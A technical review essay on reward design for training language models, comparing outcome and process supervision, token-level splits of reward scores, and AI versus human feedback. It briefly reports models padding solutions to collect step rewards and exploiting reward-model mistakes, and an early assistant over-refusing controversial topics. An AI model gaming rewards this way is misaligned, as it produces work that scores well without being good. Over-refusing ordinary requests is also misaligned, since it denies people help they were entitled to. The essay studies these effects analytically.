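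A model may also need very few bits. If it can already approach a type of problem in 1,000 ways, identifying the best one takes about 10 bits. This fits the view in Thinking Machines' post that reinforcement learning mostly searches among strategies the model can already find by chance. In the company's experiment, token scores cut training steps by a factor of 7 to 10, which is much smaller than the number of tokens in a response.

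Dense labels can also contain less new information than they appear to. The Math-Shepherd procedure labels the steps of a six-step solution by checking the answers of 40 completions. Those checks supply at most 40 bits, however many labels the developer computes from them. The extra information comes from more answer checks, and a developer could have used the same computation to check additional full solutions.

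### Recovering step rewards from totals

A count of bits doesn't show whether a learning method can use them. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) addresses this by analyzing how well a learner can do with a fixed set of $n$ solutions, each $H$ steps long. The learner receives a reward for every step under process supervision, but only the total reward under outcome supervision.

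Their method fits a step-level reward function to the totals. Among a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate functions, it picks the one whose step rewards add up most closely to the observed total $R_i$ of each solution:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_{i,h}, a_{i,h}) - R_i\Big)^2$$

Here $s_{i,h}$ is the state before step $h$ of solution $i$, and $a_{i,h}$ is the step taken. To see how we can infer the value of steps from totals, suppose a problem has two possible first steps, A and B, which lead to the same intermediate result. Either can be followed by C or D.

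| Solution | Total reward |
|---|---|
| A, then C | 0.9 |
| A, then D | 0.5 |
| B, then C | 0.6 |
| B, then D | Not in the data |

C is worth 0.4 more than D, and A is worth 0.3 more than B, so the missing total should be 0.2. The learner can therefore estimate the value of an unseen solution without a reward for any step. However, the totals don't determine whether A earns 0.5 and C earns 0.4, or A earns 0.6 and C earns 0.3. This ambiguity doesn't affect the choice among whole solutions, but it means the fitted rewards can't replace labels that identify which step is wrong.

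The calculation works only because the data include A, B, C and D. Researchers measure this property, called coverage, by comparing how often the new policy $\pi$ and the policy that wrote the data take each step:

$$C(\pi) = \max_{h,s,a} \frac{d_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{d_h^{\text{data}}(s,a)}$$

The numerator is the probability that the new policy reaches state $s$ at step $h$ and then takes action $a$. The denominator is the same probability for the old policy, which generated the data. If the new policy takes some step in 20% of its solutions and the old one took it in 5%, the ratio is 4. $C$ is the largest such ratio, so a low value means good coverage. If the new policy takes a step that the old one never took, $C$ is infinite.

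Jia and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the fitted rewards predict the average total reward $J$ of any policy to within

$$|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

The symbol $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant, and $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, such as the million in the earlier example. A developer can therefore use half the data to fit the rewards, fill in the missing step rewards in the other half, and run any method designed for process supervision. This adds the error above, calculated with the worst coverage of any policy the method might choose.

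The difficult part of the proof is ruling out errors that cancel. The fitted function could overrate the first half of every solution and underrate the second half by the same amount, and all the totals would still match. The new policy might then combine an overrated first half with a second half that isn't underrated. To rule this out, the proof relies on the assumption that the future depends only on the current state. If many solutions pass through the same state, any of their first halves can occur with any of their second halves, so errors that varied among the first halves or among the second halves would make some totals wrong. States where large errors can go undetected must therefore be rare in the data, and the new policy can visit them at most $C$ times as often as they appear there.

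### Eight times the data for twice the steps

Rearranging the theorem gives a number of solutions that is enough to keep the error below $\varepsilon$:

$$n \gtrsim \frac{H^3\, C\, \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Doubling the number of steps multiplies this number by eight if $C$ stays the same. Halving the permitted error multiplies it by four.

This is an upper bound on the number of samples outcome supervision needs. A better method or proof might lower it, and Jia and colleagues leave open whether the powers of $H$ are necessary. Their result that outcome supervision is no harder than process supervision "up to polynomial factors in horizon" rules out a gap that grows exponentially with the number of steps, but the gap could still be large enough to matter to a developer. For 10 steps, $H^3$ is 1,000, and for 100 steps it is a million. Process supervision may also need some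 of those factors of $H$, so neither figure is an estimate of the gap.

The theorem extends to comparisons, but the sufficient number of comparisons also depends on the range of total rewards. If total rewards range from 0 to $V$, this number grows as $V^2 e^{4V}$, so widening the range from 1 to 2 multiplies it by about 220. Comparisons of very unequal responses reveal little about the size of the gap because, under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge prefers a response that is 6 points better 99.8% of the time and one that is 8 points better 99.97% of the time.

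### Text almost never returns to the same state

This argument depends on many solutions passing through the same state, as they did after A or B in the example. In the usual description of a language model, however, the state is all the text so far, so two responses that differ in their first word never share a state again, even if they go on to reason in the same way.

At the last token, the state and action contain the whole response, so the coverage ratio there is the response's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Coverage of states and actions is therefore no better than coverage of whole responses, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge when they apply their theorem to DPO. They expect a larger benefit in areas such as robotics, where different sequences of actions can lead to the same position.

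This ratio can grow exponentially with length. If training makes each of the 120 tokens in the Eiffel Tower answer 10% more probable, the probability of the whole answer rises by a factor of $1.1^{120}$, or about 93,000. For an answer of 240 tokens, the factor is about 8.6 billion. Treating each sentence as a step would reduce $H$ from 120 to 6, and $H^3$ from about 1.7 million to 216. But it wouldn't reduce $C$, because the state before the last sentence still contains all the earlier sentences.

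When coverage is poor, the standard guarantees for process and outcome supervision both become too weak to be useful, because both depend on $C$. Poor coverage alone is therefore no reason to prefer dense feedback. The equivalence theorem still holds for text, but it is little help in estimating how many samples either kind of feedback would need.

Coverage doesn't have to get worse with length, though. Suppose a model solves a problem 1% of the time, and a new policy gives only those correct solutions, in the same proportions. Each correct solution becomes 100 times as likely, so $C$ is 100 whether the solutions have 120 tokens or 12,000. This is probably closer to what happens when developers train a capable model with answer checks. With a success rate of one in a million, $C$ would be a million, and feedback on partial progress should be much more valuable. Even at 1%, the learner has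 to find this policy without being misled by policies that the data cover poorly. Jia and colleagues describe methods that do this by estimating the value of unfamiliar solutions pessimistically.

### Signals that fade over later steps

Another way to deal with unique texts is to group those that mean the same thing. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026), a preprint about factory lines and AI reasoning, treats "Therefore x = 5" and "Thus we conclude x equals 5" as the same state. Even with this grouping, Emadi finds that the number of outcomes needed to judge an early step can grow exponentially.

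The key assumption is that each later step blurs the effects of earlier ones. A solution with a bad first step may recover, and one with a good first step may go wrong later, so the two become harder to tell apart. Let $\Delta^2$ measure the difference between a good and a bad version of step $t$ immediately afterwards, and suppose that at most a fraction $\eta$ of the difference survives each later step. To tell the two versions apart from pass/fail results, with a total error rate of at most $\epsilon$, a learner needs at least

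$$n \ge \frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{\eta^{H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

results. With $\Delta^2 = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.9$, a million results can reveal the quality of a step at most about 110 steps before the end. With $\eta = 0.7$, the limit is about 32 steps. Doubling the data extends the first limit by fewer than seven steps.

Each step check restarts the decay, so a developer doesn't need to check every step. By this formula, a 100-step solution with $\eta = 0.7$ needs three evenly spaced checks to keep every step within 32 steps of the next check or the final answer.

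One condition for blurring in Emadi's preprint is that any state can follow any other with at least some minimum probability. The data then regularly include every state, so coverage of states stays bounded at any length. The exponential growth of $C$ with length therefore doesn't seem to be the essential difference between this setting and the one in the equivalence theorem, although Emadi gives it as the reason the theorem doesn't apply.

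More importantly, Emadi asks whether a particular step was good, while Jia and colleagues ask how well a policy scores overall. If a step's quality is hard to detect from outcomes, the step hardly affects them. A bad step that a million outcomes can only just reveal changes the chance of success by at most about 0.05 percentage points. A developer who wants only right answers can usually ignore one such step, though a hundred of them could add up. But a model can make a mistake early on and still reach the right answer, so the bound is a good argument for checking steps when the developer wants sound reasoning.

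### A claimed gap of H/log H

Guo (2026) claims in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, that learning to verify solutions of $H$ steps takes about $H/\ln H$ times as many labelled examples with outcome supervision as with process supervision. That would be 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times as many for 100.

The claim applies when different models can reach the same answers by different reasoning, a condition Guo calls chain non-redundancy. It also concerns a verifier that judges solutions, whereas Jia and colleagues study a policy that writes them. Guo points out that the two results would be compatible, because $H/\ln H$ is well within the factor of $H^3$ that Jia and colleagues' result allows.

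But the proof doesn't establish the gap. In the main text, the error with process supervision is at most $dH\ln(n/H)/n$, and the error with outcome supervision is at least $dH\ln n/n$, where $d$ measures how complex the verifier is. Dividing the second by the first gives

$$\frac{\ln n}{\ln(n/H)}$$

For 20 steps and 10,000 examples, this is about 1.5, far below 6.7. The version in the appendix is even weaker, showing only that the error with outcome supervision is at least about $1/\ln n$ times the error with process supervision. That would be true even if outcome supervision had somewhat lower error. The appendix then states a ratio that depends on the number of examples, while the ratio in the theorem depends on the number of steps.

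Guo also reports a measured ratio of 4.8 on problems from the MATH dataset, close to the 5.4 that the formula predicts for solutions of average length. The measurement could be right even though the proof fails, but it would then be only an experimental result for one task.

### Exploring with only a final score

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest separation. It studies a learner that starts with no data and must decide what to try next.

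Their main result, which is encouraging for sparse feedback, is a method that finds a nearly optimal policy from total rewards alone. The number of episodes it needs grows as $C_{\text{cov}}H^3/\varepsilon^2$, multiplied by a term for the complexity of the candidate functions. $C_{\text{cov}}$ is the coverage that the best possible dataset would provide, so it reflects how varied the problem is and doesn't depend on the data actually collected. The method is so far only theoretical, because it involves an optimisation that generally takes too much computation to carry out.

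They also construct a two-step problem in which outcome supervision needs exponentially more episodes. The learner already knows where each action leads, and the reward depends on a weighted sum of $d$ features. About $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough with step rewards, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error, but the number grows exponentially in $d$ when the learner sees only the total reward. If all the unstated constants were 1, then for 20 features and a permitted error of 0.1 the learner would need about 40,000 episodes with step rewards and 485 million with only the total.

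This doesn't contradict either upper bound, because $C_{\text{cov}}$ isn't bounded in the separation. A learner with step rewards can succeed without good coverage by exploiting the simple form of the reward function, and adding the two rewards can hide that form. The difficulty doesn't come from the solution's length, since there are only two steps.

Exploration also affects how a learner should use the totals. In the offline setting, fitting a reward function first and then choosing a policy works if the data has good coverage. Chen and colleagues show that when the learner collects its own data, this two-stage approach can fail however many episodes it runs, because a wrong reward function can keep steering it away from the data that would correct the mistake. Their method avoids this by fitting the rewards and the expected future rewards together, and by favouring optimistic estimates,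 which encourage the learner to try unfamiliar actions. InstructGPT was also trained in two stages, but it started from a model that could already write reasonable answers, so it had much less to explore.

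## Can one score for a response be turned into a reward for each token?

A developer who has only comparisons of whole responses can still give PPO a reward at every token by computing token rewards from a model trained on those comparisons. This requires no extra labels, but it adds no information about what people prefer. If training improves, either the same judgement is easier to optimise when it is divided among the tokens, or the model's general knowledge of language helps identify which words the labellers were reacting to. The first explanation seems to matter more, because even splitting the score equally across all the tokens sometimes helps.

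### Three ways to divide a score

Suppose a developer wants a language model to write positive film reviews. The model is asked "Was the film any good?" and answers with three tokens: "Not", "bad" and a full stop. The reward model scores the answer 0.8.

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides the score using the reward model's attention weights, which measure how much the model draws on each token when it computes the final score. The method, attention-based credit (ABC), takes the weights from the last layer and rescales them to add up to one over the response. If $\alpha_t$ is the weight on token $t$, the token's reward is

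$$r_t = \alpha_t\, R(x,y)$$

With weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, the three tokens receive rewards of 0.08, 0.32 and 0.40. The reward model computes the weights anyway, so the split adds almost no computation. However, attention weights are never negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as the total. In a mostly good answer about the Eiffel Tower, the wrong year could get a large weight because it lowers the answer's score, and ABC would give it a large positive reward. The sign of the total is also arbitrary, because Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero.

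Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, use the reward model's scores for unfinished text. The layer that produces the final score can also produce one at every earlier token, in the same pass, and each token earns the change it causes:

$$r_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose the prompt alone scores 0, "Not" scores −0.4, and "Not bad" scores 0.8 with or without the full stop. The rewards for "Not", "bad" and the full stop are then −0.4, 1.2 and 0.

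Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings. The parts of a response join the team in a random order, and each part earns the average change in score when it joins. For part $i$ of $N$,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $S$ runs over every group of parts that doesn't include $i$, and $v(S)$ is the score of the response with only those parts left in. Suppose "bad" alone scores −0.8 and the full stop never matters. If "Not" joins before "bad", it lowers the score by 0.4. If it joins afterwards, it raises the score from −0.8 to 0.8, a gain of 1.6. The average is 0.6.

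| Token | Attention weights | Changes in score (RED) | Shapley values (SCAR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not" | 0.08 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| "bad" | 0.32 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Full stop | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

These numbers are invented, but the large attention weight on the full stop is realistic. In an example from Cao and colleagues, ABC gave much of the reward to the final punctuation mark and almost none to important earlier words.

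Shapley values take a lot of computation because the number of possible groups doubles with each extra part. A 53-token summary has about nine quadrillion possible groups of tokens. Cao and colleagues use an approximation whose computation grows with the square of the number of parts, and they reduce that number by grouping tokens into phrases or sentences. For a model with a billion parameters, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU hours with individual tokens as the parts and 7 with phrases. The rewards were similar, though they ran each version only once.

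SCAR's reward model has to score fragments too, which is the weakness that Zhang, who also worked on SCAR, hoped to avoid. Cao and colleagues replace the missing parts with blank spaces, and a response full of gaps probably looks less like the training data than an unfinished one does. They list this among the method's limitations.

### Token rewards from DPO

*DPO Meets PPO* gets its token rewards from a second model. Its method, reinforced token optimisation (RTO), first trains a model with DPO on the comparisons, then runs PPO with the reward

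$$r_t = \beta_1 \log \frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

plus the usual KL penalty at each token and an ordinary reward model's score at the end. With $\beta_1 = 0.05$, as in the main experiments, a token that DPO made more probable (0.9 instead of 0.6) earns about 0.02. One that DPO made less probable (0.05 instead of 0.2) loses about 0.07. PRIME's rewards for mathematics work in much the same way.

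DPO's loss depends only on the total log-ratio of each response, so, as Li and colleagues point out, any way of dividing the reward among the tokens fits the loss equally well if it adds up to the right total. If the trained model gives a low reward to a wrong year but not to the words around it, that must come partly from what it learned in pretraining and partly from other comparisons in which responses with wrong years were rejected.

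There is also something circular about RTO. If the DPO model's probabilities were exactly right, that model would already be the best policy and PPO would have nothing to add. The settings make the new policy go further than DPO did. The KL penalty has a weight of 0.01, a fifth of $\beta_1$, so without the reward model's score the best policy would be

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{5}$$

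This exaggerates every change that DPO made. That may be why RTO needs the reward model's score, which, according to the paper, prevents extremely long or short answers.

### Why the best policy can stay the same

Extra rewards can easily teach a model the wrong thing, as step rewards did when models learned to pad their solutions. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a kind of extra reward that avoids this. It gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pays the learner the change in potential at every step:

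$$r'_t = r_t + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Over a response of $T$ tokens, each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r'_t = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t + \Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_1)$$

All responses to a prompt share the same first state $s_1$, which is the prompt itself. If every finished response has a potential of zero, their total rewards all shift by the same amount, so the best response doesn't change. This method is called potential-based shaping.

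RED satisfies the condition, with the reward model's score for the unfinished text as its potential. Its token rewards add up to the final score minus the score of the prompt alone. If the prompt in the example had scored 0.1, "Not bad." would have earned 0.7 in total instead of 0.8, and every other answer to that prompt would also have earned 0.1 less than its score.

Neither ABC nor SCAR is potential-based shaping, although the papers on both claim the same guarantee. ABC's proof defines the potential as the final score multiplied by the attention weights so far. "Not bad." and "Not good." share a state after their first token but have different final scores, so the formula gives that state two potentials. SCAR's proof shows only that each response's token rewards add up to its original score. That is enough to keep the best policy the same, because the objective depends only on the total.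 The same is true of ABC when its token rewards replace the final score.

However, PPO credits each token only with the rewards from that point on, not the total, because a token normally can't affect earlier rewards. In ABC and SCAR, a token can affect earlier rewards. For example, replacing "bad" with "good" changes the final score and therefore the reward for "Not", and PPO ignores that part of the effect. If a score is split equally over 120 tokens, the last token gets credit for only 1/120 of its effect on the score but still receives its full KL penalty. PPO could therefore converge to a policy other than the best one, and neither proof rules this out.

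RTO changes the objective because it adds DPO's log-ratio to the reward model's score. *DPO Meets PPO* also tests a version that subtracts the whole response's log-ratio at the last token, which makes it potential-based shaping.

| Method | Total reward for a response | Potential-based shaping? |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights (ABC) | Original score | No |
| Changes in score (RED) | Original score minus the prompt's score | Yes |
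| Shapley values (SCAR) | Original score | No |
| DPO log-ratio (RTO) | Original score plus the log-ratio | No |
| RTO with the log-ratio subtracted at the end | Original score | Yes |

### If the objective is the same, why would training improve?

Li and colleagues prove that shaping leaves every token's advantage unchanged when the value estimates are exact. PPO with a perfect value model would therefore make the same updates with or without RED, so any benefit from RED must depend on errors in the value model. Eric Wiewiora showed, for a simpler kind of learner, that shaping is equivalent to starting the value estimates at the potential. By analogy, RED acts like an initial value estimate based on the reward model's scores for unfinished text.

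When the final score differs from the predicted score, PPO usually multiplies the difference by 0.95 for each token it passes back through, so the first of 120 tokens gets only about 0.2% of it. Splitting the score across tokens moves some of the reward closer to the early ones, even if the split is inaccurate.

If this is the main benefit, crude splits should help too, and some do. In the ABC experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model trained as a helpful assistant had an average reward during training of 5.78 with one final reward, 6.44 with an equal split and 6.55 with attention weights. The equal split contains no information about which tokens mattered, yet it achieved 86% of the gain from attention weights. When GPT-2 had to write longer film reviews, of up to 160 tokens, training often collapsed with one final reward but remained stable with any of the splits.

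Li and colleagues tested inaccurate splits of the score by adding random noise to RED's token rewards and adjusting the last one to keep the total the same. Even when the noise varied as much as the rewards, the model got a higher reward than with ordinary PPO. RED helped much less with RLOO, an algorithm that has no value model and compares each response with others to the same prompt. On a question-answering task, RED raised the average score by 2.0 points with PPO and by 0.3 with RLOO. Li and colleagues attribute this to RLOO's dependence on good and varied samples, but we would also expect it if RED mainly compensates for a poor value model.

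However, the accuracy of the split matters in some cases. For film reviews of ordinary length, the average reward was 7.21 when the whole reward came at the end, 6.60 when it was split equally between tokens and 8.32 when it was split by attention weights. But the attention-weight method, ABC, did badly in the question-answering experiments with RED, where LLaMA-7B scored −0.43 with ABC and 1.46 with ordinary PPO.

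Cao and colleagues repeated the assistant task with the same models and code but got a different result for the equal split, which scored 6.17, below the 6.93 for a final reward. SCAR scored 7.31. These are scores on test prompts after training, whereas the ABC figures are averages during training, so an equal split might speed up learning but lead to a worse final model. The reported variation across five runs is 0.00 or 0.01 for all three methods, which is surprisingly little for reinforcement learning.

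### Paying the same reward at different times

The best evidence that timing matters comes from the tests of RTO in *DPO Meets PPO*. The paper trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, and tested it on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with reference answers. The scores below are win rates, adjusted for length on AlpacaEval 2 and for style on Arena-Hard.

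| Training method | When the reward arrives | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No reinforcement learning | 17.4 | 13.2 |
| Ordinary PPO | End of response | 19.5 | 16.2 |
| RTO | Every token | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| RTO's rewards, delayed | End of each sentence | 23.8 | 19.0 |
| RTO's rewards, delayed | End of response | 21.1 | 13.1 |
| RTO with the log-ratio subtracted at the end | Every token | 27.5 | 19.2 |

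RTO beat PPO by 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.1 on Arena-Hard. The delayed versions are more informative because they change only when the reward arrives. Moving it from every token to the end of the response lowered the score by 5.9 points on one test and 7.2 on the other. With the whole reward at the end, RTO did slightly better than ordinary PPO on AlpacaEval 2 and worse on Arena-Hard, so its gains don't seem to come from adding DPO's log-ratio to the objective. The last row supports this, since removing the log-ratio from the total made little difference.

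RTO also matched PPO's AlpacaEval 2 score with about an eighth of the data. Whether this reduced the need for human labels depends on the DPO model's training data. If that model had already trained on all the comparisons, RTO needed fewer generated responses but just as many human labels.

The paper also supports token rewards with a theorem. Suppose the vocabulary has $A$ tokens, responses have $H$ tokens, and a strong language model gives its most likely response a probability of at least $A^{-\xi}$. Finding that response can take $A^H$ attempts if the learner gets only a score for each whole response, but at most $A^{\xi+1}$ if it gets a score for every token. With two possible tokens, three positions and $\xi = 1$, these figures are eight and four. However, the theorem's token scores are the strong model's own log-probabilities, which add new information at every token. RTO has to estimate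 its token rewards from comparisons of whole responses, so the theorem supports collecting denser feedback but doesn't show that dividing sparse feedback among tokens helps.

### Were the baselines as well tuned?

Ordinary PPO and RTO were run with different settings. PPO had a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁷ and an 8-billion-parameter reward model, which was also used to initialise its value model. RTO had a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and a 1-billion-parameter reward model. The larger reward model should have favoured PPO, if anything, but a cleaner control would run PPO with RTO's settings and smaller reward model, without the token rewards.

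The PPO baseline was clearly weak in the paper's second experiment, on summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred RTO's summaries to PPO's 67% of the time, but it also preferred the summaries of the model from before reinforcement learning to PPO's, 59% to 41%. PPO had apparently made the model worse, so beating it isn't very impressive. RTO's 61% win rate against DPO is a better test, but with 100 summaries the margin of error is almost 10 points.

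The ABC and SCAR experiments used the same PPO settings for every method within a task. This comparison may not be fair, because dense and sparse rewards may work best with different settings. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* acknowledges that its search for settings wasn't wide, and that other settings might have made training with a final reward fail less often. The splitting methods also have a setting for the mix of token rewards and final reward. SCAR used 80% token rewards in two tasks and 100% in the third, and Li and colleagues advise running several experiments to find the best mix.

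Raising PPO's shrinking factor from 0.95 to 1 might help the baselines a lot, because it passes the whole final surprise back to the first token, however long the answer is. It also makes the advantage estimates noisier, so it might not work better overall, but testing it would show how much of the benefit comes from splitting the score and how much from removing the shrinkage.

### Do higher rewards mean better answers?

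Making a reward easier to optimise also makes the reward model's mistakes easier to exploit. Li and colleagues applied RED to three models on two tasks, and the average score given by the reward model went up in all six cases. They also had GPT-4 compare each trained model's answers with those of the same model before reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the trained model won minus the percentage it lost.

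| Task and model | Ordinary PPO | PPO with RED |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, LLaMA-7B | +2.0 | +39.0 |
| Questions, LLaMA3-8B | +12.5 | +13.0 |
| Questions, Qwen2.5-7B | +6.5 | +5.0 |
| Summaries, LLaMA-7B | +15.0 | +33.0 |
| Summaries, LLaMA3-8B | +59.5 | +57.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5-7B | +31.0 | +44.0 |

Li and colleagues emphasise win rates, but on questions the two newer models also lost more often with RED, which cancels most or all of the improvement. The percentages are all multiples of half a point, which suggests 200 comparisons each. With so few, chance could explain differences of up to about 16 to 19 points, so only the first row shows a clear improvement.

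Another experiment combined separate reward models for helpfulness and harm. RED increased the share of safe responses with PPO, but with RLOO it lowered that share from 44% to 37% while raising the helpfulness score from 1.33 to 2.27. In theory, RED shouldn't change the trade-off between helpfulness and safety, because it doesn't change how responses rank by total reward. But training stops long before reaching the best policy, and RED can affect which goal the model makes progress on first.

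Some of the improvement could also come from AI judges' preference for longer answers. Without the adjustments for length and style, RTO's lead over PPO is 9.6 points instead of 7.5 on AlpacaEval 2, and 5.8 instead of 4.1 on Arena-Hard. By that measure, length and style explain between a fifth and a third of the lead.

Length is less likely to explain SCAR's results on summaries, because Cao and colleagues limited the summaries to 53 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred SCAR's summaries to those from ordinary RLHF 61.2% of the time. On the assistant task, where answers could run to 256 tokens, GPT-4 Turbo preferred SCAR's answers 56.3% of the time. ABC has the highest win rate over ordinary RLHF, 69.3% on the assistant task, but its researchers report no adjustment for length, so part of that lead may come from longer answers.

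## How does AI feedback compare with human feedback in cost and reliability?

Every method for dividing a score among tokens starts from comparisons of whole responses, which an AI judge can supply as well as a person can. In experiments from 2023, AI comparisons cost 10 to 25 times less than human ones, and the AI judges agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. At that price, buying more labels can reduce the effect of random mistakes, but it doesn't correct the mistakes an AI judge makes repeatedly. People also share biases, so human labels aren't a perfect standard.

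### Replacing the human labels for harm

An early Anthropic assistant, trained on human comparisons, often refused to discuss controversial subjects because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful prompts. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to fix this by using a model to label harm, while keeping human labels for helpfulness.

Their method has two stages. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answered prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. It then criticised its own answer according to one of 16 written principles and rewrote it, repeating this four times per prompt. The team fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewrites. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt, and another model judged which was less harmful according to a randomly chosen principle. Each label consisted of the probabilities this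 model gave the two choices, such as 0.7 and 0.3. The team trained one reward model on about 183,000 of these AI comparisons and 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness, then ran reinforcement learning as usual.

Crowdworkers found the resulting model less harmful than one trained entirely on human labels, at a given level of helpfulness. However, the two models had learned from different instructions. When Anthropic collected the human labels, it asked workers to choose the more harmless response, which favoured evasion. In the final test, it told workers to prefer an open explanation to an evasive answer if both were harmless. The test therefore penalised the evasion that the model trained on human labels had learned, so some of the improvement may come from better instructions rather than the AI judge.

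The experiment does show that AI labels are easier to revise. When Bai and colleagues found the model too harsh or accusatory, they could rewrite the principles and generate new labels. With human labels, they would have had to brief the workers again and pay for another round of labeling.

### Two sets of labels for the same responses

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared the two more cleanly by having PaLM 2 L, a Google model, judge pairs of responses from existing datasets of human comparisons. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to train PaLM 2 XS, a much smaller model. People judged the results on summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue.

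| Result | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, win rate over the starting model | 73% | 71% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful dialogue, win rate over the starting model | 64% | 63% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless dialogue, share of harmless responses (64% before training) | 76% | 88% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 78% | 91% |

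In direct comparisons with the model trained on human labels, the model trained on AI labels won 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful dialogue, so the two were effectively tied. AI labels did better on harmlessness. Both kinds of training also made summaries longer, from an average of 132 characters to just over 160, and adjusting for length removes about half of each model's lead over the starting model.

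The tie is a little surprising because the reward models trained on AI labels predicted human choices less accurately. Their accuracy on summaries was 74.2%, against 79.3% for the reward model trained on human labels. On helpful dialogue, the figures were 67.8% and 76.0%. Lee and colleagues also tested two prompts for the AI judge. One led to a more accurate reward model than the other (77.9% against 74.2%), but the resulting summariser was worse, losing 59% of comparisons with the other prompt's summariser. This is only one pair of models, but it suggests that a reward model's accuracy on human comparisons is a rough guide to its usefulness in training.

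### A simulated crowd

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built a simulator for testing training methods without paying people. It used 13 AI annotators, made by giving different prompts to GPT-4, ChatGPT and Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Their choices matched the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, about as often as a fourth crowdworker's did (66%). One of the GPT-4 prompts reached 68%.

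These numbers sound low partly because the majority is often wrong. Suppose each worker independently picks the better response 74% of the time. A majority of three is then right 83% of the time, and a fourth worker agrees with it 66% of the time, which matches the experiment. A judge that was always right would agree with the majority only 83% of the time. By the same calculation, the simulated annotators, with 65% agreement, would be right about 73% of the time, and the GPT-4 prompt, with 68%, about 77% of the time. Real errors aren't independent, since some pairs are harder than others, but agreement figures clearly should be compared with a maximum well below 100%.

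In their best result, Lee and colleagues found that PaLM 2 L agreed with people on 78.0% of summary comparisons, slightly above the 73% to 77% agreement between people on the same dataset. But they tested the model only on pairs where the human annotator had been confident, which are presumably easier.

AlpacaFarm also gave a result less favourable to AI labels. Dubois and colleagues trained a small model with PPO on different labels, and crowdworkers compared its answers with those of Davinci-003.

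| Labels used for training | Win rate, people judging |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 44% |
| Simulated crowd with added noise | 43% |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| People | 55% |

GPT-4's labels gave about half the improvement that human labels did. The standard error on each win rate is around 1.7 points, so the five-point gap is about two standard errors of the difference. The evaluators came from the same pool of crowdworkers as the labellers, which would favour the model trained on human labels. Bansal and colleagues found a similar effect when the evaluation took the same form as the training feedback.

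The simulated crowd was much better at predicting which training methods would work with human labels, which was its intended use. Its ranking of methods and existing models correlated at 0.98 with the human ranking.

### Would copying the judge work better?

When Sharma, Keh and colleagues published *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* in 2024, developers often fine-tuned a model on answers from GPT-3.5, then trained it further on preferences from GPT-4, a stronger model. The second step might help only because the first used a weaker teacher. If GPT-4 is good enough to judge a small model's answers, it can also write better answers for the small model to imitate. The paper argues that this difference in teachers explains much of the apparent benefit of AI feedback.

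Sharma and colleagues tested several open models. Each first imitated a teacher's answers on 10% of the prompts, then trained with DPO on an AI judge's comparisons of answers to the remaining 90%. With GPT-3.5 as the teacher and GPT-4 as the judge, the comparisons usually raised the win rate by more than 10 points over imitation of GPT-3.5. But models that imitated GPT-4's answers to all the prompts did at least as well. When GPT-4 was both teacher and judge, the comparisons added little or nothing. Results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4.

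They illustrate a possible reason with a made-up problem that has 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers centre on the 80th percentile of quality and the student's on the 40th. Training on comparisons of the student's answers can make it favour its better ones, but if it almost never produces an answer as good as the teacher's, there are few answers of that quality to reinforce. Training the student to copy the teacher gives it those answers directly.

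In these experiments, the same model provided the training preferences and evaluated the results, and no people checked them. If that model favours writing like its own, models that imitate it would have an advantage, although models trained on its preferences should also score better. Sharma and colleagues warn against applying their conclusion to human feedback, because people find it easier to compare answers than to write good ones.

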